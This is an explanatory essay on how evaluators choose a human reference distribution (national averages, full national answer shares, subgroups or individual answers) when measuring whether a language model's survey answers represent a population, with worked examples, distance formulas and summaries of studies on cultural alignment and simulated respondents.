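# Choosing the reference distribution when measuring whether a model represents a population

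## What it means to compare a model with a population

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People ask these programs about political issues such as abortion and immigration, and the answers tend to favor one side. To find out whose views the answers resemble, researchers usually take a survey that people have already answered, put the same questions to the model, and measure how much the two sets of answers differ.

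Evaluators still use the method of two 2023 papers, although the models tested in them are long obsolete. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups within it. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did something similar across countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world.

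Survey answers must be summarised before a model can be compared with them, and the method leaves open how to do this. The reference distribution is the human answers, summarised in a chosen way for a chosen population. The same model, given the same questions from the same survey, can look representative under one summary and very unrepresentative under another.

### From a survey to a response distribution

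A closed survey question offers a fixed list of options, and each respondent picks one. The response distribution is the share of respondents who pick each option. For a question with four options, it is four numbers that add up to 1.

Counting respondents gives the right shares only if everyone in the population had the same chance of being sampled, which is almost never true. Kaminska (2020), in *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data*, gives an example from the European Social Survey. In many countries, the survey picks addresses at random and then interviews one adult at each. If an address is picked, an adult who lives there alone is certain to be selected, while each adult in a household of two has a one-in-two chance, and each in a household of three has a one-in-three chance. A raw count therefore overrepresents people who live alone and any opinions more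 common among them.

The remedy is a survey weight, a number that sets how much each respondent's answer counts. In the address example, someone from a two-adult household gets twice the weight of someone who lives alone. Pollsters then adjust the weights so that the sample matches known facts about the population. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes the weighting of a survey of 5,166 US adults in August 2026. Each person starts with a weight that reflects their chance of being recruited, and Pew then calibrates the weights to benchmarks that include age, education, religion and party. Pew also interviewed extra Asian Americans to measure this small group more precisely, and the weights reduce the group's share of the sample to its share of the US population.

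Santurkar and colleagues write the result as a weighted sum over the respondents $h$ in a set $H$:

$$D_H(q) = \sum_{h \in H} w_h \, F(h,q), \qquad \sum_{h \in H} w_h = 1$$

Here $F(h,q)$ is person $h$'s answer to question $q$, written as a list with a 1 at the chosen option and 0 everywhere else. If the survey has no weights, every $w_h$ is 1 divided by the number of respondents.

Weighting can change survey results considerably. When Kaminska tabulated how often Austrians use the internet, 19.5% answered "never" and 52.5% "every day" before weighting. With weights, the figures were 16.6% and 57.8%. The unweighted "never" figure fell outside the 95% confidence interval for the weighted one, which ran from 14.6% to 18.8%.

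Even a well-weighted distribution is an estimate. In the 2026 Pew survey, the margin of error is 1.6 percentage points for the full sample but 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later. Weighting corrects only imbalances related to the traits the pollster weights on. After recruitment, dropout and non-response, only about 3% of the people Pew originally approached remain in the sample. If they differ from everyone else in some way unrelated to those traits, weighting won't correct the difference.

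### From a model to a response distribution

A survey respondent answers a question once, but a model can answer it differently on different runs. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and normally draws one at random. So a single model also has a response distribution, which can be measured in two standard ways.

One way to get a model's response distribution is to read it from the next-token probabilities. The evaluator shows the model a question with lettered options, looks up the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gives A 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.03 and D 0.02, with the remaining 0.50 spread over tokens that aren't answers, its response distribution is (0.60, 0.30, 0.06, 0.04).

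The other way is to ask the model the question many times and count its answers, which is slower but needs no access to the model's internal probabilities. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) drew 500 answers from each model to each of 193 World Values Survey questions. It marked replies that fitted none of the options as invalid, much as a pollster records a non-response.

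Many recent studies instead take a shortcut and ask the model to state the percentages outright ("A: 40%, B: 35%..."). This measures something different, because a model can report that 30% of Germans hold a view without expressing that view 30% of the time. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated the difference by telling models a coin's bias and asking them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the bias they had been given. Their stated percentages were much closer, as were sequences of 30 flips written out in a row.

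In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict the opinions of particular groups. On 37% of World Values Survey questions, the option with the highest stated percentage still differed from the option with the highest token probability. Which method comes closer to the human distribution can depend on the model. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer when they stated the distribution than when evaluators sampled answers and pooled them, but models built to predict human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. Two evaluators can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake, even apart from differences in prompt wording.

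### Four candidate references

In an invented country, groups A and B each make up half the population. A survey asks everyone one question on a four-point scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Group B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Whole country | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

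The most compact reference is the national mean, which is the average answer after coding the options as numbers. Here it is 2.5, which is not one of the options people can choose.

The full national distribution keeps the share of respondents who chose each option, here a quarter each. GlobalOpinionQA uses one such distribution for each country and question. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that pooling a country's respondents ignores the large differences of opinion among them, and call this a simplifying assumption they had to make.

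Subgroup distributions keep the rows for A and B separate. A subgroup, or cell, is a set of people who share one or more recorded traits, and it can be as broad as "women" or as narrow as "women aged 30 to 49 with a degree". Narrower cells have fewer respondents. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human answers, grouped people by only one trait at a time because combining two or more made the groups too small for a reliable distribution.

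Finally, the evaluator can keep the individual answers and check whether the model, given a description of a particular person, picks the option that person picked. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, leave this off their list of human references. They regard it as a related problem, personalisation, since predicting what one user prefers does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. That seems right for chatbots, but studies that use models in place of survey respondents do score individual matches, so individual-level matching is an option there.

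Each step from individual answers to group shares to national shares to the mean loses information. A model that reproduced every person's answer would also reproduce the shares and the mean, but a model can reproduce the mean while getting the national shares, group shares and individual answers wrong.

### Two distances

To score a model against a distribution, an evaluator needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. Two measures cover most of the literature. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

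$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

The differences between groups A and B are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.40. This means that 40% of the answers in one group would have to change for the two groups to match.

Total variation takes no notice of how far along the scale an answer has to move. The Earth Mover's Distance, also known as Wasserstein-1, does. It is the least amount of probability, times the distance moved, that turns one distribution into the other. On a scale of $K$ ordered options with equal steps between them it has a simple form:

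$$\mathrm{EMD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. Dividing by $K-1$ makes the largest possible value 1. For group A the running totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and for group B they are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.0, and a third of that is 0.33.

Both distances run from 0 for identical distributions to 1, though papers often reverse them so that higher means better. Santurkar and colleagues, for instance, report 1 minus the Earth Mover's Distance. Some answers have no natural place on the scale, so they compared refusals separately and gave a final option of "neither" or "about the same" the average value of the other options.

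Meister and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4's stated percentages lay at an average total variation distance of 0.229 from the answers of the groups it was imitating. This was closer than a uniform distribution over the answer options, which uses no knowledge of the groups and lay at 0.363. GPT-4's token probabilities were farther away than the uniform distribution, at 0.550.

A model might answer the four-point question with 2 half the time and 3 the other half, no matter whom it is supposed to represent.

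| Reference | Result for the model |
|---|---|
| National mean | 2.5 against 2.5, a perfect match |
| Full national distribution | TV 0.50, EMD 0.17 |
| Group A | TV 0.50, EMD 0.23; mean off by 0.5 |
| Group B | TV 0.50, EMD 0.23; mean off by 0.5 |
| Individual answers | right for 25% of people, the same as random guessing |

Half the country chose 1 or 4, but the model never gives either answer. The total variation distance between the model and each group is 0.50, which is larger than the 0.40 between the groups. An evaluator who compared only the means would report no error.

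### What the score is for

Whether any of this counts against the model depends on what someone wants from it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could represent people who disagree. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, and is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions a public finds acceptable. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a given perspective on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a given population does. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three with a proposal to cut immigration drastically. An Overton model sets out the various positions, a steerable model argues from the far left or the far right as asked, and a distributional model answers "No" 80%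 of the time if 80% of the population opposes the proposal.

Only distributional pluralism includes a reference distribution in its definition. An Overton model needs a list of defensible views, and their popularity doesn't matter once they are on the list. Steering needs data on how often people give each answer only when the requested perspective belongs to an actual group of people. For example, we need a poll to check whether a model answers as a Russian would, but not to check whether it has argued consistently as a utilitarian.

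Evaluators use these scores in three ways, and the first is to judge a model's default answers, given without any hint about whom it should speak for. Durmus and colleagues found that the defaults of their 2023 model were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. On some questions, its answers were not close to those of any population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose. Such a score can expose a slant, but whether a high score should be the goal is much less clear. Santurkar and colleagues offered their measure as a probe and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general-purpose assistant should target.

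Others judge steering, which means getting a model to answer as a given group or person would. This is usually done by training the model further on suitable data or by giving it a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as someone with stated traits. The evaluator has to check that the answers moved towards the group's, since any unusual instruction will change them. Wu and Bodhwani suggest subtracting the distance after steering from the distance before, so that a positive result means the answers moved closer. The check matters because steering can overshoot. In response to a GlobalOpinionQA question, about 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The 2023 model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when told to answer as someone from Russia, so it went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high.

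The remaining use is to judge simulated survey respondents, where the model stands in for people whom a researcher would otherwise interview. The right reference depends on the task. A rough poll forecast needs only the right share of people giving each answer, while filling in answers that particular panel members skipped requires predicting each person's answer correctly. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 500 members of a Dutch panel, using each person's background and earlier answers to predict later ones. With GPT 5.4 on the panel's recurring questionnaires, adding personal information raised the rate of exact matches only from 47.8% to 53.1%. The gap between the simulated and real response distributions, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, fell by about two fifths. Some of that fall may simply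 reflect more varied answers, because a model given no information about the respondents will tend to give all 500 of them much the same answer.

In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research sees serious risks to validity when synthetic answers are used beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. A simulator's advantage over a simple baseline can also be small. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a total variation distance of 0.045 on questions held back from training, against 0.056 for repeating the national figure. The raw and weighted distributions for the Austrian internet question are 0.054 apart, about five times the simulator's advantage of 0.011, though this is only one question in one country.

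## The case for national averages

Of the four references, the national average discards the most information. Its best defence comes from cross-cultural researchers, who want to measure societies and think averaging is the right way to do it.

### Culture as a property of societies

Some properties, such as a country's level of income inequality, belong to groups and not to their individual members. Geert Hofstede, whose surveys of IBM employees shaped much of the field, thought of culture this way and wrote that "cultures are not king-size individuals". *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) explains the idea that culture arises from interactions between people and is more than an extension of their individual traits.

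Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *On “Nationology”* that one person's survey answer reflects the surrounding culture, but also temperament, personal history and how that person happened to read the question. They base their case for nations on the "miracle of aggregation", their term for how averaging over many people largely cancels out these individual deviations and leaves the country's central tendency. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that pulls people towards a common centre, where subcultures exert a pull of their own but stay within the nation's orbit.

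The evidence comes from the World Values Survey, where individuals' values clustered in concentric circles around their nation's centre. When people were averaged by town or region, nationality accounted for most of the variation between those averages. Groups within five large countries clustered by nation, and ethnicity, language, religion and socio-demographic category explained almost nothing beyond nationality. If this is right, a model that matches Brazil's average has captured most of what is distinctively Brazilian, and separate targets for Brazil's regions or religious groups would add little.

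The result for towns and regions is less surprising than it sounds, because averaging within a town removes most individual disagreement before the comparison between nations. The "noise" that averaging removes includes both errors, such as misread questions, and sincere disagreement with what most compatriots believe. The errors are worth removing, but whether the disagreement counts as noise depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

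Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, argue that comparing societies and comparing minds are separate projects. Cross-cultural psychology studies how culture shapes individuals, and typically looks for traits that people have whether or not anyone measures them. Comparative culturology, their name for Hofstede's tradition, studies differences between societies. Its dimensions are constructs that researchers assemble from related variables, even if no single factor underlies them. Minkov and colleagues conclude that the two fields cannot use the same validation methods.

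That conclusion bears on a standard objection to country means. According to *Clusters of cultures*, survey items usually fail tests of whether people in different countries understand them in the same way, which suggests that the means aren't fully comparable. Defenders can reply that a test designed for individual traits doesn't settle whether a national score is valid. That reply doesn't address response style, which the paper also raises as a problem. If people in one country tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, their average shifts whatever their values are. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the shift.

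### Placing a model on a cultural map

A well-known way to evaluate models against national averages uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a chart on which each country is a point. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed OpenAI's models on this map, and later extended the work to GPT-4o. Those models are now history, but researchers still use the procedure:

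1. Take people's answers to ten questions in the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. The topics include happiness, trust, respect for authority, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. Tao and colleagues had data on 393,536 respondents.
2. Standardise the answers and run a principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of the answers that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first two become the axes.
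3. Rescale each person's two scores to the map's units, with $x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38$ and $y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$. Then average the scores by country. Tao and colleagues ended up with 107 points.
4. Put the same questions to the model, with the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Repeat with nine variants, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen".
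5. Convert the model's answers with the same weights and formulas, average over the ten wordings, and measure the straight-line distance from the model $m$ to each country $c$:

$$d(m,c) = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When Tao and colleagues told it to answer as someone born and living in a given country, its average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose to 2.43, and for 29% of countries the distance did not shrink.

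The map loses information even before anyone averages by country, because its two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the ten answers. A model could have exactly the same position as Finland on the map and still disagree with the average Finn on several questions, if the differences cancel out on both axes.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all landed in the self-expression half, in line with the Western lean of the earlier models. Their exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Mistral-7B's shift was almost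 three times the average gain GPT-4o had made from being told the country.

### Scoring against Hofstede's dimensions

Hofstede's framework describes a country with six scores, including individualism, power distance (roughly, how far people accept unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance. Researchers calculate the scores from the pooled answers to a 24-item questionnaire, the Values Survey Module. To evaluate a model, they give it the questionnaire, calculate its six scores and compare them with the country's published ones.

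In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, with published national scores. They told each model to be "an average person from" one of 20 countries and asked the questions in 20 languages. The models gave similar answers for every country, close to the middle of nearly every scale. India had the smallest raw difference from the published scores and so appeared to be the best-represented country, but only because Indian culture is near the global average.

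To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided the country's own distance from the global average by the model's distance from the country:

$$\text{deviation ratio} = \frac{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d} |G_{c,d} - \bar{G}_d|}{\text{average difference between model and country } c}$$

Here $G_{c,d}$ is country $c$'s score on dimension $d$, and $\bar{G}_d$ is the average of all countries on that dimension. If the difference in the denominator is also a mean over the six dimensions, a model that gave the global average for every country would score 1. The United States scored 1.99 and Bangladesh, the lowest, scored 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for most countries the models, taken together, did worse than giving the global average.

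The published scores are in dispute. Komisarof and Akaliyski distinguish three major sources of country scores associated with Hofstede. The individualism scores on his website go back to the IBM surveys of 1967 and 1973. In 2023 the consultancy The Culture Factor adopted newer scores, which correlate with the old ones at 0.75 and put East Asian countries at about the midpoint or closer to the individualist end. A model that portrays an East Asian country as strongly collectivist would match the old scores better than the new ones.

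### Training a model towards a country

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey to train models towards the values of particular countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient, and dropped those about facts or personal habits. They then sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, in proportion to the country's mix of sex, age and education.

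For each respondent and question group, Agarwal and colleagues had a language model turn the survey answers into five realistic requests for advice. Each request came with one reply that fit the respondent's values and another that conflicted with them. A worker's views on protest, for example, might become a question about whether to join an unofficial strike. They used these preference data to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The training raised the probability of the reply that fit the respondent's values relative to the one that conflicted with them.

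The training data preserve individual respondents' views, and the national average comes in only at the evaluation. For that, Agarwal and colleagues turned to GLOBE, a separate study that scores 62 societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and future orientation. The trained model answered 100 open-ended dilemmas for each dimension, and another model rated every answer from 1 to 7. The error is the mean absolute gap between the model's average ratings $\hat{\mu}_{d}$ and the country's scores $\mu^*_{c,d}$:

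$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9} |\hat{\mu}_{d} - \mu^*_{c,d}|$$

Training reduced the error for all five countries, by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%, and even adding the country's nine GLOBE scores to the prompt often didn't help. Some of the improvement seems to come from the survey answers themselves. With equal amounts of Indian training data, examples built from real respondents cut the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for examples built from invented personas.

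The remaining errors are large compared with the differences between countries. For India, the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, while the five countries' GLOBE profiles differ from one another by 0.494 on average. The five trained models differ by 0.089, about 18% of the real spread. The Indian model's error fell by 0.361, much more than the models differ from one another, so most of the improvement probably came from a shift shared by all five. GLOBE surveyed middle managers, so a perfect score would mean that a model matches a country's managers, but not necessarily its population.

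A blind comparison with human judges gives some independent support. Agarwal and colleagues showed 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of answers from the trained and original models, and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the trained model was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where it did not differ significantly from chance. The judges saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

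The judges also gave their own preferences, but Agarwal and colleagues based the results on the judges' answers about their country because the sample was too small and too young to represent a population. One Japanese judge wrote that society there emphasises harmony, while they personally cared more about individual expression. Defenders of national averages would see no problem with this answer, because a person can know what is typical in their country and still differ greatly from it.

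### Practical advantages

National averages cover much of the world, with 107 countries on the cultural map and 102 in the revised individualism scores. An evaluator can use a published table and doesn't need individual records or enough respondents to fill every subgroup. *Cultures and Persons* attributes the field's focus on nations to practical reasons like these. It adds that wealth and inequality figures are also readily available by country, so researchers can check cultural scores against them.

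The averages also have low sampling error. For a simple random sample of $n$ people whose answers have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,200 respondents, about the usual minimum in the Integrated Values Survey, and a standard deviation of 3 on a ten-point question, the 95% margin of error is about 0.17 points, compared with 0.59 for a subgroup of 100 people. This precision applies only to the human averages. Nguyen and Ahmad found that the combined variation in a model's answers across repeated runs and reworded prompts exceeded the spread between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question.

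Averages are easy to read, too. A developer who learns that a model is closest to Finland and farthest from Jordan can see at once which way it leans. Comparing full distributions on ten questions in 107 countries would produce 1,070 results. The average is a sensible first check on whether a model favours one part of the world.

### What an average cannot register

Agarwal and colleagues themselves call country averages "only one operationalization" of the aim of representing diverse values. An average doesn't show spread, so the model that only answered 2 or 3 could match the invented country's mean exactly.

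A national average can stay the same while a country polarises. If half the population moves up two points and the other half moves down two, the mean doesn't change. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a study of 76 countries, tracks how far apart country means are and uses a separate measure, "within-country heterogeneity", for disagreement inside each country.

An average can also hide a minority. If 90% of people answer 3 and 10% answer 9, the average is 3.6. It is also 3.6 if 40% answer 3 and 60% answer 4, in which case the country has no strong supporters. Akaliyski and colleagues found that ethnic and religious groups explain little beyond nationality, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the people who answer 9 may be scattered across all of those groups.

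## The case for a country's full range of answers

The share of people who gave each answer would show that 10%, whether or not its members have any recorded trait in common. Supporters of this reference go further and say a model should reproduce these shares, because a country split 60 to 40 over divorce has no single view for a model to represent.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing distributions instead of averages, because both groups of people and language models have distributions over answers. Matching answer frequencies in countries or regions was the most common combination when Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and by human reference. It accounted for 10 of 38 entries (some papers were entered more than once).

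Opinion within a country is often divided. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no answer exceeds 60% in 56.8% of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA. In the remaining pairs, one answer clearly dominates, and a model that usually gives that answer is behaving correctly, because the aim is to match how much people disagree, even when they disagree little.

### Counting kinds of people instead of averaging them

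Psychologists had made a similar case against averages before anyone applied surveys to chatbots. Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, among the most widely used in the field, arranges ten basic values, including conformity, hedonism and benevolence, in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so people who care most about conformity tend to care little about hedonism. Schwartz describes a whole culture by averaging its members' ratings.

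Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object that averaging a country's answers treats people like the items of a questionnaire. Psychologists average items only after checking that they correlate, and nobody runs that check on the inhabitants of a country. It would often fail, because the value rankings of an ideal conformist and an ideal hedonist correlate at −0.94. In a country of these two people, the average rank of every value would lie between 5 and 6.25 on a scale from 1 to 10. Those averages describe someone who cares about all the values about equally, which neither person does.

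Their alternative is to count how many people of each kind a country has:

1. For each of the ten values, write down the ranking that the circle implies for someone who puts that value first.
2. Take a person's ratings, subtract that person's own average rating, and correlate the result with each of the ten ideal rankings.
3. Assign the person to the type with the highest correlation, provided it is at least 0.50. Otherwise, leave the person unclassified.
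4. Calculate the share of each type in each country.

Witte and colleagues classified more than 92,000 respondents in 30 countries by the values they put first, using two rounds of the European Social Survey. In the later round, 32.0% of Finns belonged to the universalism type, which puts concern for all people and for nature first. Of the countries surveyed, Finland had the highest share of universalists and Lithuania the lowest, at 2.0%. Yet about two-thirds of Finns were not universalists, including 24.9% who put benevolence first, 12.1% who put self-direction first, and 21.3% who fitted no type.

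The unclassified group is a weakness of the method. It included about 30% of all respondents and 54.0% of those in Israel in the earlier round, and its size depends on where the researchers set the cut-off. Witte and colleagues also converted the shares into ranks before comparing countries, so a type that leads by one percentage point counts the same as one that leads by twenty. Neither problem undermines their argument against averaging people who want opposite things, but a model evaluator would do better to keep the shares.

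### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues brought the comparison of national distributions to language models in 2023. Of GlobalOpinionQA's questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. If $P_m(q)$ is the model's response distribution on question $q$ and $P_c(q)$ is that of country $c$, the similarity between model and country is an average over the $n$ questions:

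$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left[1 - \mathrm{JS}\big(P_m(q), P_c(q)\big)\right]$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is based on how far each distribution is from the midpoint between the two. Durmus and colleagues note that other measures would fit the same framework. Their formula calculates the country shares from unweighted counts of respondents.

The model's default answers leaned Western, and the researchers also tested whether the language of a question changed its answers. They translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the answers to the Russian versions still resembled opinion in the United States, Canada and parts of Europe more than opinion in Russia. On another question, 57% of respondents in Turkey said a government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model agreed when told in English to answer as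 someone from Turkey, but defended free speech when asked in Turkish.

The model was nearly certain on more than one question that divided people, including the choice between democracy and a strong economy. Durmus and colleagues point out that models trained with human feedback (people's ratings of a model's answers) tend to spread their probability less evenly than models without this training.

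### Right on average, too narrow in spread

An early example of the problem dates from 2023, when ChatGPT 3.5 rated political and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), using personas that matched 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Its average ratings were fairly close to the human averages and put the groups in largely the same order, but on many questions its ratings varied much less than people's.

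When simulated answers vary less than real ones, they mislead anyone who uses them to plan a survey, because the number of respondents needed to detect a change grows with the square of the standard deviation. ChatGPT's answers implied that 33 partisans would be enough to test whether hostility between American partisans had grown since 2012, while the human data implied almost ten times as many. The standard deviation was 16.1 in the simulated data and 31.4 in the human data, and this difference alone makes the estimated sample size nearly four times too small. The rest of the error came from ChatGPT exaggerating the change.

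A later model, Socrates-DPO, also gives a narrower range of answers than people do. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that, on survey outcomes held back from the model's training, the median ratio of its standard deviation to the human one was 0.49. Its answers varied less than people's on 92.4% of outcomes, and on 28 outcomes it gave every simulated person the same answer.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human participants in an unpublished 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The models reproduced the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. For the number of packs people bought, however, no model came as close to the human distributions as a baseline that ignored the conditions and always gave the pooled human distribution. The baseline has an advantage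 because it is built from the answers it has to match. Even so, some models that matched the human means well did worse than the baseline, so ranking models by how well they matched the means would have been misleading.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that models answer so uniformly because a question calls for a prediction, and the most accurate prediction is always the most likely answer. If 60% of a country says yes, a model that always says yes will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while a model that says yes 60% of the time will match only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Training that rewards the best single answer therefore pushes a model away from the population's proportions. This explanation is plausible but not settled. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), earlier work found that GPT-3.5 gave nearly identical answers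 to some nuanced questions when asked repeatedly, but this does not establish that training with human feedback caused the narrow answers of newer models.

### Widening the answers without moving the mean

If a model has the right average but too little spread, an obvious remedy is to widen its distribution afterwards. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, after first trying to get the averages right. They built each persona from one real respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, turning each answer into a sentence about the person's values. They then asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4, other World Values Survey questions and averaged each model's probabilities over the personas from each country.

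With value personas, the mean error in the predicted national averages across ten countries was 0.108 of the response scale. It was 0.138 with personas that listed traits such as age and education, and 0.154 when the prompt named only the country. Ghana had the largest error with country prompts, and value personas reduced it from 0.174 to 0.121. Each value persona contained ten answers from a real person in the country, so the prompts already gave the models some information about that country's answers.

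Value personas also made the answers more varied, but still much less varied than people's. The usual way to increase variety is to raise the temperature $T$, a setting that replaces each probability $p_k$ with $p_k^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. When $T$ is above 1, this flattens the distribution. It also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so Abels and colleagues added a second factor:

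$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the number assigned to option $k$, and $\beta$ is whatever value restores the original mean. An invented answer on a four-point scale shows the effect:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 3.19 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.058 | 0.174 | 0.450 | 0.318 | 3.03 |
| Temperature of 2, mean restored ($\beta \approx 0.24$) | 0.035 | 0.133 | 0.438 | 0.394 | 3.19 |

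The variance rises from 0.39 to 0.63 and the mean does not change. Abels and colleagues chose $T$ for each question by fitting it to the human answers to all the other questions. They give no number for the gain, but their charts show that the variance of the corrected answers is much closer to that of people's answers. The reduction in error from 0.154 to 0.108 comes entirely from the personas, because the correction cannot change a mean.

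Matching the variance of a country's answers doesn't guarantee that the distribution has the right shape. The correction usually flattens a single peak without splitting it in two, so in a country with two opposed camps, the second peak would have to come from differences between the personas. The correction also can't add an answer that the model gives zero probability.

Lowering the temperature, by contrast, which puts more of a model's probability on its top answer, increased the error in the national averages for every type of prompt. So even a researcher who cares only about the mean has a reason to keep the less likely answers.

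### Training on national distributions

Another approach is to train a model on the shares directly. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, gave models a World Values Survey question and the name of a country, and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Training then adjusted the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human shares and these probabilities:

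$$\mathrm{Loss} = \sum_i P_{\text{human}}(o_i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(o_i)}{P_{\text{model}}(o_i)}$$

The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. A model can't get a low loss by always picking the most popular answer.

Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 150 questions in 46 countries and tested them on other questions and countries. They also ran a control in which they replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one. These are the Earth Mover's Distances for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024:

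| Test | Before training | After training, random country | After training, correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, new African countries | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| New questions, new African countries | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Average of all five tests | 0.136 | 0.076 | 0.067 |

Training halved the average distance. But most of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country, so the model had mainly learned how people generally spread their answers. Naming the right country helped on questions from the training set but made almost no difference when both the question and the country were new.

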